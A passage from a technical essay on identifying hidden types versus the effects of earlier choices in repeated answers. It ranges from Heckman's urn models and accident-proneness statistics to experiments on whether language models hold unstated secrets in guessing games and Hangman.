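For ten types, this means 19 choices for a binary question (q = 2), seven if q = 4 and four if q = 7. They also show that if the types' distributions over d options are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, any d of them are linearly independent with probability one. Types in a language model may be less varied. If every type chooses between the same two of a question's ten options, the question is effectively binary.

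### When the assumptions fail

All of these theorems assume that a run's answers are independent given its type. This assumption fails if an earlier answer affects a later one, or if the type changes during the run. Three choices allow a partial check, because AAB, ABA and BAA must be equally common if the assumption holds. However, they could also be equally common if it fails.

Allman and colleagues assume that the number of types is known and describe this as crucial to their approach, but choices don't necessarily reveal that number. Every mixing distribution has the same first three moments as some mixture of at most two types, so a two-type model can always fit the true distribution of three choices exactly. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across runs, types at 0.211 and 0.789 in equal shares give the same distribution of triples. A fourth choice separates the two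 populations only slightly, with P(AAAA) at 0.200 for the even spread and 0.194 for the two types. In general, r types can always fit the distribution of 2r − 1 choices, so detecting that r types are too few takes at least 2r choices per run.

Zhang and Martinez show how misleading a statistical model with too few types can be. They had seven open-weight language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items under three prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, for 52,500 judgments in total. A common analysis divides the items into two types, those with right candidate answers and those with wrong ones, and assumes that all items of a type have the same chance of being accepted. Zhang and Martinez checked the results against human labels.

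Items with the same label differed a great deal. Within each label, the correlation between two judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The two-type model's 95 percent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and benchmark half. The two-type model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, by a median of 0.31. Many items had been accepted either ten times or not at all, so the best fit put the two types' acceptance rates close to 0 and 1 and counted the language models' consistent mistakes as correct judgments.

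More judgments per item did not solve the problem. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.90 and a true total error rate of 0.25, the two-type model underestimated that rate by 0.225 with three judgments per item and by 0.216 with twenty. Zhang and Martinez attribute this to judgments not being independent given the label. We could equally say that there were many more than two types, because each item had its own probability of acceptance.

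Their alternative lets this probability vary among items with the same label according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. This adds one unknown, the correlation between judgments of the same item. Four judgments per item then give as many equations as unknowns, but Zhang and Martinez prove that two different solutions can fit the same data for a substantial set of parameter values. Five judgments are enough for almost all values. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new model's 95 percent intervals covered the true rate of wrong acceptances in 19 of 21 cases. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.90, it underestimated the total error rate by about 0.19, even with ten judgments per item. As the correlation approaches 1, all judgments of an item become identical, so repeated judgments give no more information than a single one.

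Types that are nearly alike are also hard to separate, even when the theorems apply. The two-type solution divides S by V, and V is small when the types are close together. With 1,000 runs of three choices, the standard error of S/V is about 0.06 if the types are at 0.75 and 0.25. If the types are at 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error is about 1.6, more than three times the largest possible value of S/V when the mean is one half. Matching the precision of the first case would take several hundred times as many runs.

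The judging experiment shows the same difficulty in practice. Zhang and Martinez used the new model to rank items by how likely their answers were to be right. When a language model's acceptance rate for right answers exceeded its rate for wrong ones by more than 0.8, a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one 96 percent of the time. When the difference was below 0.2, this happened 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. This second group includes seven cases in which the language model accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

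### How many runs the estimates need

If a mixture is identifiable, some methods will find it given enough runs. Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* that if the number of types is known, the estimated types and shares converge to the truth whenever the estimated distribution of whole groups of choices does. They also suggest that the requirement of 2r − 1 choices is probably pessimistic, and that two or three choices are likely to be the most useful in practice. This may be right for rich data, such as the word meanings in their experiments, but it is too optimistic for binary choices, because fewer than 2r − 1 of them leave more unknowns than equations unless some of the types are deterministic.

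Treating each run's share of A's as its type's probability of choosing A exaggerates the differences between runs. If every run tosses a fair coin four times, one run in eight gives four identical answers and looks deterministic. Vinayak and colleagues show that the error of this method shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t with t choices per run, while better methods can achieve 1/t when there are enough runs.

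Matching the moments is one of these better methods, but high moments are difficult to estimate. In Tian and colleagues' guarantee, the part of the error bound due to the limited number of runs grows slightly faster than 3ᵗ, so each further choice requires about nine times as many runs to keep that part constant. This is a worst case, and Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood avoids the breakdown that moment matching suffers when t is large. They trace this kind of estimation problem back to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s tried to estimate the distribution of ability among test takers from short tests.

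Analysts can also lose information by using too little of each run. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) suggest in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that splitting long groups of observations into pairs or triples, as some methods do, may severely limit what we can learn about the mixture. For example, someone who collects ten answers per run but reports only the overall share of A's and how often two answers agree has kept only two of the ten moments.

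### Measuring randomness without recovering the types

If we only want to know how random a typical run is, and not the whole mixture, pairs of choices may be enough. The average variance within types is P(AB), which is 0.1875 in all three populations in the first table, so their differences don't matter for this purpose.

Pairs also give an upper bound on the share of runs that are deterministic. A run that isn't deterministic has p(1 − p) of at most 1/4, so the share of such runs is at least 4P(AB). In all three populations 4P(AB) is 75 percent, so at most 25 percent of runs can be deterministic. The third population has exactly 25 percent, and the first has none.

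Ahdritz and colleagues develop this idea in their theory of higher-order calibration. They show that n answers per case are enough to estimate the first n moments of the true probabilities, and then ask which measures of average randomness we can calculate from those moments. The Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), needs only two answers per case. The Shannon entropy, which is measured in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin, isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of moments gives its average exactly. In our three populations its average is 0.81, 0.76 and 0.75 bits, although all three have the same pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues approximate it with polynomials, which require more answers per case as the permitted error gets smaller.

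They also prove that knowing the average of every concave measure of randomness is equivalent to knowing the whole mixing distribution. We can therefore avoid the identifiability problem only by choosing a particular measure in advance.

More answers per case also require more cases. In one method, Ahdritz and colleagues tally how often each option appears in a case's n answers and estimate the distribution of these tallies. Their bound on the number of cases grows with the number of possible tallies, which is at most kⁿ with k options. A binary question has only n + 1 possible tallies, but four answers to a ten-option question have 715. For an error of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, their formula gives about 1,300 cases with four answers to a binary question, 8,200 with two answers to a ten-option question, and 100,000 with four. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer cases may be enough.

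To test the method on the CIFAR-10H photographs, they trained an ordinary image classifier and divided the photographs into 100 groups according to its predictions. They then used several labels per photograph to estimate the average Shannon entropy of the human labels in each group. The estimates became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and improved significantly when they used more than two.

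## Stable differences or the effect of earlier choices

The theorems on repeated choices assume that a run's answers are independent once we fix its type. Without this assumption, two A's in a row could mean either that the run favored A from the start or that answering A once made the second A more likely. Statisticians and economists have long faced this problem in data on accidents, jobs and purchases, and it also arises in any conversation where a language model can see its earlier answers.

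Heckman distinguishes two explanations for why past behavior predicts later behavior. In true state dependence, experiencing an event changes a person's later behavior, so an otherwise identical person who had not experienced it would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, past behavior predicts later behavior only because both reflect lasting differences between people that the researcher hasn't measured (heterogeneity).

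The distinction matters for policy. If being unemployed makes people more likely to be unemployed later, a temporary program that keeps them in work can lower unemployment for years. If instead some people are more prone to unemployment, the benefit ends with the program. Heckman notes that economists had built theories on each assumption.

### Accidents and contagion

The problem first arose in accident statistics. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001) recounts that the British government set up a research board during the First World War because so many workers were being killed or injured in its war factories. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) studied why some people have repeated accidents or attacks of disease.

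*Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies* (Neyman, 1979) explains a model of accidents using the example of London bus drivers. Each driver has accidents at random at a fixed rate, and these rates vary between drivers according to a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. The yearly counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, which fitted the data well. Neyman and Grace Bates later examined a rival model, based on the work of George Pólya, in which all drivers start with the same risk, but each accident changes the chance of another (contagion) and experience can make drivers safer. To their surprise, this model also implied a negative binomial distribution.

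Suppose half of the drivers have no accident in their first year, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. All three models in the table produce exactly these counts.

| Model | Accidents per driver in year two | The same, for drivers with none in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed personal rates, spread exponentially around a mean of 1 a year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone starts at a rate of 0.69, and each accident adds 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
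| Everyone's rate is (1 + n)/(1 + t) after n accidents in t years | 1 | 0.5 |

Neyman says that counts from a second year remove the ambiguity, but they separate only the first two models. Under pure contagion the number of accidents would double, whereas the model in the last row matches the one with fixed rates in every later year too. If personal rates are fixed, (1 + n)/(1 + t) is the average rate among drivers who have had n accidents in t years. The same formula can therefore describe either how a driver's record changes the driver's accident rate or how we can estimate a fixed rate from that record.

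*On a general class of "contagious" distributions* (Feller, 1943) analyzes a family of distributions that includes some from Greenwood's work. Earlier researchers had tried to separate the explanations using counts from one period, but *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (Bates and Neyman, 1952) shows that this requires histories of the same individuals. Heckman credits these two papers as the seminal work on the problem. *Accident Proneness* (Kemp and Kemp, 2005) reviews five competing models of accidents, several of which lead to the same distributions of counts. It concludes that attempts to reduce accidents by identifying the right model have been largely ineffective.

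### Four urns

Heckman explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person has an urn, draws a ball in each period and puts it back. A red ball means the event happens, such as a woman working that year.

If all urns are identical and never change, past draws don't help predict later ones. If the urns differ between people but never change, a person's past draws are evidence about what is in their urn. The theorems on repeated choices cover this case. If everyone starts with the same urn but each red draw adds another red ball, the draws themselves change the later odds, which is true state dependence. Finally, the urns may start out identical and then drift, as chance replaces some of the balls after each draw, whatever color was drawn. Past draws are again evidence about an urn's contents, but they become less informative over time.

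The table gives an example of each urn, with the probabilities for two draws in a row.

| Urn | Red, red | Red, black | Black, red | Black, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: one red ball and one black | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Different: half the people have three red and one black, half the reverse | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| Reinforced: one red and one black, plus a red ball after every red draw | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
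| Drifting: one red and one black, with a random ball replacing one of the two after each draw | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |

The last row describes the second and third draws. The first two draws from the drifting urn are independent, because everyone has the same urn at the first draw.

The different urns and the drifting urns give pairs of neighboring draws the same probabilities, so we need draws further apart to distinguish them. With different urns, the correlation between two draws is 0.25 at any distance. With drifting urns, it is 0.25 for neighboring draws, 0.125 for draws two steps apart and 0.0625 for draws three steps apart.

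Heckman also describes a version of the reinforced urn that resets. When a person draws a black ball, the urn loses all the red balls added during the latest run of red draws. This is a natural model for skills that are useful only while someone stays in a job.

### Why pooled data overstate the effect of past choices

To measure state dependence, a researcher might regress each choice on the previous one, pooling everyone's data. With two choices per person, the slope is the share of people who choose A after choosing A, minus the share who choose A after choosing B.

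If earlier choices have no effect, this slope equals the intraclass correlation. It is 0.25 when half the people choose A with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.25, and 1 for deterministic types. A researcher who read it as the effect of the previous choice would be wrong, because that effect is zero. Pooling can also bias other estimates. Heckman shows that if having children makes women less likely to work, a pooled regression that includes past work understates this effect.

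The standard remedy is to give each person a separate intercept, so that the regression compares each person only with themselves. This works for long histories but fails badly for short ones. Suppose each person makes three choices, and we regress the second and third on the choice before. A person contributes only if their first two choices differ. The slope within that person is then 0 if the third choice repeats the second and −1 if it switches back to the first. The slope can never be positive, and for people who toss a fair coin each time it averages −0.5. Heckman similarly warns about estimates from only two periods.

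Heckman instead modeled the choices and the unmeasured differences together. In this model, a woman works in a given year if her score is above zero. The score is the sum of measured influences (such as education, children and other family income), an effect for each earlier year of work, and a normally distributed term for everything unmeasured. A woman's unmeasured terms can be correlated across years.

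The data came from a long-running survey of American families and covered white women who stayed married to the same man. Heckman estimated the model using data from 1968 to 1970 for 198 women aged 45 to 59 and 332 women aged 30 to 44. In the older group, 83 percent worked in all three years or in none, as did 76 percent of the younger group.

For the older women, Heckman estimated that an earlier year of work raised the score by 1.46 when he treated the unmeasured terms as independent over time, and by 0.136 when he allowed them to be correlated. For a woman who would otherwise have an even chance of working, the larger estimate implies a 93 percent chance after one earlier year of work, and the smaller one implies 55 percent. For the younger women, the estimates were 1.14 and 0.116.

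Heckman concluded that past work affects the later choices of older women, but found no evidence of this for younger women. The finding for older women is tentative. In the preferred version of the model, the effect was about twice 0.136 but fell just short of significance by one standard test. Another test supported an effect, but Heckman describes this evidence as weak unless the spread of the unmeasured terms stays constant over time. The evidence for heterogeneity was strong in both groups. For the older women, the unmeasured terms had a correlation of about 0.92 between neighboring years and 0.85 between years two apart, which suggests that the differences between women fade slowly, as in the drifting urn.

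Forecasts for 1971 to 1973 show that an effect of past choices can be a poor substitute for lasting differences between people. Of the 198 older women, 76 worked in all three years. A model that included an effect of past work but no unmeasured differences between the women predicted about two, and a model that included neither predicted about 37.

These results depend on the assumption, which Heckman could not test, that past choices do not affect the unmeasured influences on later choices. A woman who works may learn skills that the survey does not record. Her past work would then affect her later choices partly through those skills, and the method would count that part of the effect as heterogeneity.

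### An urn that no number of repeats can reveal

An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. The probability of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Now suppose each person has an urn that never changes, and their chances of drawing red, p, are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. The probability that a randomly chosen person draws red twice is the average of p², which is also 1/3.

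The match holds for sequences of any length. For a sequence with a reds and b blacks, in any order, the growing urn gives

(1 × 2 × … × a)(1 × 2 × … × b) / (2 × 3 × … × (a + b + 1)) = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

and the people with fixed chances give

∫₀¹ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

For example, red, red, black has a probability of 1/12 in both populations, even though people in the first start out the same and become different through early luck, while people in the second differ from the start. A researcher who watched each person make a thousand draws still could not tell which population it was. Each person's share of reds also settles down over time in the growing urn, and the final shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

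Stronger reinforcement makes people look more like fixed types. If each draw adds s balls of the color drawn, the correlation between any two draws is s/(s + 2). With s = 18 it is 0.9, and the results look like those of a population of nearly deterministic types, although every urn started with even odds. Heckman notes that the same equivalence holds for any urn that adds the same number of balls whichever color is drawn, and that the chances in the matching population follow a beta distribution.

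A sequence of choices is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many times each option appears, not on the order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of two-way choices has the same distribution as one produced by picking a probability p at random once and then making every choice independently with that p. So if earlier choices influence later ones in a way that leaves the order irrelevant, some population with fixed types would produce exactly the same distribution of choices.

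The sequence has to be one that could continue forever. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and we draw both without putting the first one back. Drawing red then black is as likely as drawing black then red, so the order doesn't matter. But we never draw two reds, whereas any mixture of coins that gives red half the time would sometimes give two reds in a row.

When the order of outcomes matters, it can reveal state dependence. In Heckman's reinforced urn, which gains balls only after a red draw, the probability of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while that of black then red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Fixed types would make the two orders equally likely. With about 465 pairs of draws, a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman with the insight that histories can distinguish state dependence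 from fixed types when red and black draws add different numbers of balls.

If the same choices are more likely in one order than another, that proves only that something changes over time. From the second draw on, the drifting urn gives red, red, black more often than red, black, red, by 1/32, even though no draw affects its contents. A simple trend can also make black then red more common than red then black. Heckman finds a related limit in the model of women's work. If both working and staying home change a woman's later choices, we can learn only the difference between the two effects from the data, and whatever they have in common looks like a trend.

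### Changing the history

An experiment can distinguish populations that passive observation can't. Suppose we assign each person's first ball at random instead of letting them draw it, and then apply the urn's usual rule. In the growing urn, the chance that the next ball is red is 2/3 for people assigned red and 1/3 for people assigned black. For people with fixed chances, it is 1/2 in both groups. If people had drawn the first ball themselves, the difference between those who drew red and those who drew black would have been 1/3 in both populations.

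*Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Aguirregabiria and Carro, 2021) uses a hypothetical experiment of this kind to define the average effect of a past choice. Firms are randomly assigned to be active or inactive in a market. The effect is the share of the first group that is active one period later minus the share of the second group that is active then.

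Such an experiment must change only the history. If a government pays firms to enter a market, for example, the payment might also improve their finances. An imposed choice may also affect later behavior differently from a free one. The result applies only to the point where the experimenter intervened. In the growing urn, fixing the first draw changes the chance of red on the next draw by 1/3, but fixing the eleventh changes it by only 1/13, because the urn already holds 12 balls by then.

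### Limiting how a choice can depend on the past

Without an experiment, researchers have to restrict how the past can affect current choices. In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) consider a population with a known number M of permanent types. They assume no formula for how each type chooses, but they use covariates, which are measured conditions that vary over time and affect the choices.

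If the previous choice has no direct effect, identifying M types without covariates requires 2M − 1 periods, as in the earlier results for repeats of one question. Covariates can reduce this to three periods because the same types and shares must fit the choices under every sequence of conditions. For example, with a covariate that takes nine values, three periods can identify up to ten types.

The types must respond to the covariate in sufficiently different ways. Kasahara and Shimotsu express this with a matrix that has one row per type. The first column contains ones, and each other column gives the types' probabilities of choosing A under one condition, meaning one value of the covariate. With M types, they require M − 1 conditions for which this matrix is invertible. Suppose three types choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under one condition and 0.8, 0.4 and 0 under another.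 The matrix is not invertible, because every type's probability falls by 0.1 and the last column therefore equals the second minus 0.1 times the first. It would be invertible if the third type's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 instead. The types must also differ in how often they start with a particular combination of choice and condition, or the method needs a fourth period. Finally, the conditions must change in the same way for every type, and any condition must be able to follow any other.

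If the previous choice can affect the current one, six periods are enough. The proof uses only histories in which the choice and the condition have the same values in periods one, three and five. Within a type, each period depends only on the one before, so periods two, four and six are independent once we fix the periods between them. This restores three independent observations per person. The types must differ in how they leave this fixed state and return to it, and in how they leave it the last time. Two types answering a two-option question can meet these conditions without any covariates. With a covariate that changes in the same way for every type, four periods can be enough.

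The growing urn does not contradict this result, because both the urn and the matching population with fixed chances are outside the model. The urn's next draw depends on every earlier draw, not just the last one, and the population has infinitely many types.

### The average effect in a logit model

If researchers also assume a logit formula, they can measure state dependence without recovering the types. In the simplest model that Aguirregabiria and Carro study, a person chooses A with probability

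q = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)) after a B, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β))) after an A.

The value of α can vary between people in any way, while β is the same for everyone. The effect of the previous choice on a given person is p − q. β alone doesn't determine the average effect, because the effect also depends on α. If β is 1, the effect is 0.23 for a person with α = 0 but 0.004 for one with α = 5.

Aguirregabiria and Carro prove that four periods are enough to determine the average effect exactly. Economists had generally believed that finding it requires the distribution of α, which a short history can't provide.

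To see why, compare the sequences AABB and ABAB. After the first A, their probabilities are p(1 − p)(1 − q) and (1 − p)q(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) = e^β,

which doesn't depend on α. The ratio is therefore the same for everyone, and P(AABB)/P(ABAB) in the whole population gives e^β. The same identity also implies that

p − q = (e^β − 1) q(1 − p).

Here q(1 − p) is the probability that a person switches twice in a row, whichever option came first. Its average across people is P(ABA) + P(BAB), so the average effect is

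(e^β − 1) × [P(ABA) + P(BAB)].

Suppose half of the people choose A with probability 1/3 after a B and 2/3 after an A, and the other half choose A with probability 2/3 after a B and 8/9 after an A. For both groups e^β is 4. P(ABA) + P(BAB) is 5/54, so the formula gives an average effect of 3 × 5/54, or about 0.28. This matches the average of the two groups' effects, which are 1/3 and 2/9. If each group starts at its long-run share of A's, the chance of an A in the pooled data is about 0.40 higher after an A than after a B.

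The formula can be badly wrong if the past matters in some other way. In the growing urn, AABB and ABAB both have a probability of 1/30 (counting red as A), so the estimated effect is zero even though every draw changes the urn. In Heckman's reinforced urn, the formula even gives the wrong sign. AABB has a probability of 1/48 and ABAB 1/36, and the estimated effect is about −0.05. The true effect of a red first draw is positive, because it raises the chance of another red from 1/2 to 2/3.

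The logit formula is also a restrictive assumption. According to Aguirregabiria and Carro, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues had earlier found in numerical work that the possible range for an average effect can be very wide if researchers assume no particular distribution for the random part of the choice.

### Types that change over time

A run's type may also change during the run, like the contents of the drifting urn. In a hidden Markov model, the chooser is in one of r hidden states at each step. The next state depends only on the current one, and each choice depends only on the current state. Allman and colleagues prove that the model is generically identifiable from 2k + 1 consecutive choices among κ options, where k is large enough that

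(k + κ − 1)! / (k! (κ − 1)!) ≥ r.

With two options, this means 2r − 1 choices, the same number as for r permanent types. More options reduce the number, as they did with permanent types. Ten hidden states need 19 choices with two options, seven with three and five with four. The proof applies Kruskal's theorem to three groups of choices, those before, at and after the middle step, which are independent of one another given the hidden state at that step.

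The result assumes that the number of states is known and that the overall chance of being in each state stays constant over time. It also holds only "generically", so it does not cover some important cases. For example, if the state is drawn at random at each step, independently of the previous state, successive choices are independent and reveal no more than single choices do.

Identifying a hidden Markov model doesn't settle whether earlier choices affect later ones. Suppose a chooser starts with A or B at equal odds and then repeats the previous answer 80 percent of the time. The previous answer may cause the next one, or a hidden state that stays the same with probability 0.8 may determine each answer. Both processes give every sequence of answers the same probability, so the order of the answers can't distinguish them. If an experimenter replaced one answer with its opposite, the next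 answer would match the replacement 80 percent of the time if the previous answer causes the next, and 20 percent of the time if a hidden state determines each answer and the replacement doesn't alter that state.

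## What a language model carries from one answer to the next

A language model usually carries only the text of the conversation from one answer to the next, whereas people carry memories, skills and habits, only some of which a survey records. This limits where a model's hidden type can exist, and it makes the effect of earlier answers much easier to establish for a model than for people.

### Text as the model's state

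Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens so far determine a model's internal state, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The software stores intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but it computes them from those tokens, so they can't differ between runs with the same text.

Two runs with identical text therefore have the same probability of answering A, apart from small hardware effects. If one run is more likely to answer A and another is more likely to answer B, their texts must differ. When the prompt is the same, the difference must be in the text the model sampled.

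This partly answers whether a model that answers A in half of its runs has hidden types or chooses at random. If the answer is the first token after the prompt, every run has the same prefix and so the same one-half probability of A. The runs therefore can't be divided into A types and B types beforehand, and each answer is a coin toss. If the model writes some reasoning first, the runs can diverge in that reasoning. The two opening arguments in the earlier example behave exactly like types, except that an analyst can read them in the text.

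Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks a few questions, and finally asks for the number. Suppose we play many times with the same questions, using temperature 0 for every answer except the last, which we draw at a higher temperature. All the games have the same text until the model names its number, but the numbers may still differ. The difference can only arise when the program draws the final answer, so no game had its own number before then.

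### Games with a secret

Shanahan and colleagues make a similar argument about twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. They argue that a chatbot answering the questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. Each answer shrinks the set of objects that remain possible. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits. If the guesser then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

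A single game can't distinguish a player who picks a secret number before answering from one who picks it afterward. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 10, and the only question is whether it is above 5. A player who picks a number at random and answers truthfully produces each of the ten possible combinations of answer and number with probability 1/10. A player who says yes or no at random, then picks at random from the five numbers that fit the answer, produces the same probabilities. We can tell the two apart by saving the conversation after the answer and asking for the number in two separate copies. The first player names the same number both times, while the second does so one time in five.

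In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten named things, then had a second model ask it yes/no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which option the model had chosen. GPT-4o changed its reported choice in 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with named things, and the models they tested changed it at least once in almost every game. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, so these changes came mainly from the new questions and answers added to the conversation, not from random draws.

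Luo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to hold on to their goals. Shkolnikov argues that no choice existed in the first place, and tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and asked the model to choose one secretly, and the experimenter wrote the reply "DONE". When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. They kept a secret very reliably once it was in the text. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, and their reports hardly ever changed during the game. In a third version, the program sampled a choice and added it to the history, and later answers followed it in about 99 percent of copies.

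Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model retains a chosen number that it hasn't stated. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, inserted a fixed reply confirming that the model had done so, and then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on up to 10, using a separate conversation for each question. If a model chooses the number i in a share wᵢ of runs and always answers truthfully, the probability of a yes to question i is wᵢ, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1. With 200 trials per question, the sum was within 0.05 of zero for 11 of the 17 models, which answered no almost every time.

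But a model can have a sum near 1 without having a secret. For one version of GPT-4o, the sum was 1.085 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. With ten numbers, it answered yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials and yes to 6 in 20 percent. Since all the trials had the same text before the question, we can treat them as copies of one conversation. If we asked one copy about 7 and another about 6, both would answer yes about 12 percent of the time, which would be impossible if they shared one fixed secret.

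Contradictions within a game are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model contradicted itself in 86.5 percent of 200 games, but it still did so in 79 percent when they named the object at every step, so a missing secret can't be the main cause. In a number trick that works for any four starting numbers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right result in all 150 trials, while no model without written reasoning got more than 39 right. This success doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 remembered its numbers from the start, because a reasoning model can pick them at the end and work through the steps in writing.

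### Hangman

In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter appears. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model can't host the game properly if its only input is the public conversation. Suppose the board shows a four-letter word with A in second place and E at the end, so both "cake" and "game" still fit. If the player guesses K, the host must reveal the letter if the word is "cake" but not if it is "game". But the model gets the same text in both cases, so the probabilities for its reply are also the same, and the reply can't be certain to be right for both words.

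Baldelli and colleagues state their theorem a little too broadly, because a model that used the word "cake" in every game would be an exception. Their proof rules out only a secret that differs between runs with the same text, which is the case that matters for hidden types.

To test the theorem, they let each game run for four turns and then made copies of it. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a given candidate, using five that fitted the board, including the revealed word. A game passed if the model confirmed only the word it had revealed. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that passed.

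| Game and what the model sees | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public text only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, plus all its earlier hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, plus private notes it rewrites each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Patient, public text only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Patient, plus all its earlier hidden reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
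| Patient, plus private notes it rewrites each turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the gains came from the extra text. Four existing memory systems passed at most 14 percent of Hangman games because they store and retrieve material from the public conversation, which never contained the secret. Qwen3 32B often failed when it played the patient because it openly named the illness it was supposed to keep secret.

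### Commitment before the answer appears

A model can settle on an answer some time before it writes it, and this is easy to mistake for a hidden type. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a format that put the verdict last. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

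δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where each probability is the model's probability of continuing with that verdict from that point. They dated the commitment to the first token at which δ favored the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 0.88) and after which it never switched sides.

On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable, depending on the task. The measure δ matched the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. When asked which of two sums was larger, the model was right 84 percent of the time, but δ just before the verdict always indicated the answer the model gave.

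These runs used temperature 0, so repeating a question would produce the same text and the same commitment. The text so far determines the commitment, so every run with that text shares it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related effect in models trained as assistants, which have largely settled on a topic before they write the first token of a reply to an open-ended prompt. Such a plan makes runs of the same prompt alike, so it can't divide them into types.

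With random sampling, runs from the same prompt can end up favoring different answers as their texts diverge. Suppose that shortly before the verdict, half of the runs have text that gives A a probability of 0.95 and the other half have text that gives it 0.05. If we drew several verdicts from each of these texts, the intraclass correlation would be 0.81. If we generated every verdict from the end of the prompt instead, it would be 0. Moving the starting point later can't lower the correlation, because the average probability of A stays at one half while its variance across texts can't fall. The same model's verdicts can therefore look purely random or look as if they came from a population of nearly deterministic types, depending on where in the text we start.

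### Thirty answers in one conversation

Suppose each run had a permanent type and nothing else affected its answers. Asking a question thirty times in one conversation would then give, on average, the same share of each answer as asking it once in each of thirty fresh contexts. A run of type p would answer A in a share p of its turns, and the average of p across runs is P(A).

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They wrote 36 questions on nine topics. Each topic had four questions, which asked for a random choice, an opinion, an easy fact and a hard fact. They shuffled the options every time. The B-score of an answer is its share in the fresh contexts minus its share within the conversation. The table shows results for the most common answer in the fresh contexts.

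| Type of question | GPT-4o, fresh contexts | GPT-4o, one conversation | Mean B-score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Hard fact | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Easy fact | high | almost unchanged | 0.06 |

For facts, the last column covers only cases where the most common answer was wrong. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70 percent of fresh contexts but used all ten digits about equally often within a conversation.

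Permanent types can't explain a fall from 0.77 to 0.29. Part of any B-score comes from picking the most common answer and measuring its share in the same data, but with 30 answers and four equally likely options, this adds only about 0.09.

Vo and colleagues attribute the change to the model's access to its earlier answers. But the conversation also repeats the question up to thirty times, and a repeated request for a random digit may itself suggest that the user wants a different digit. Separating the two effects would require changing the answers while keeping the questions the same.

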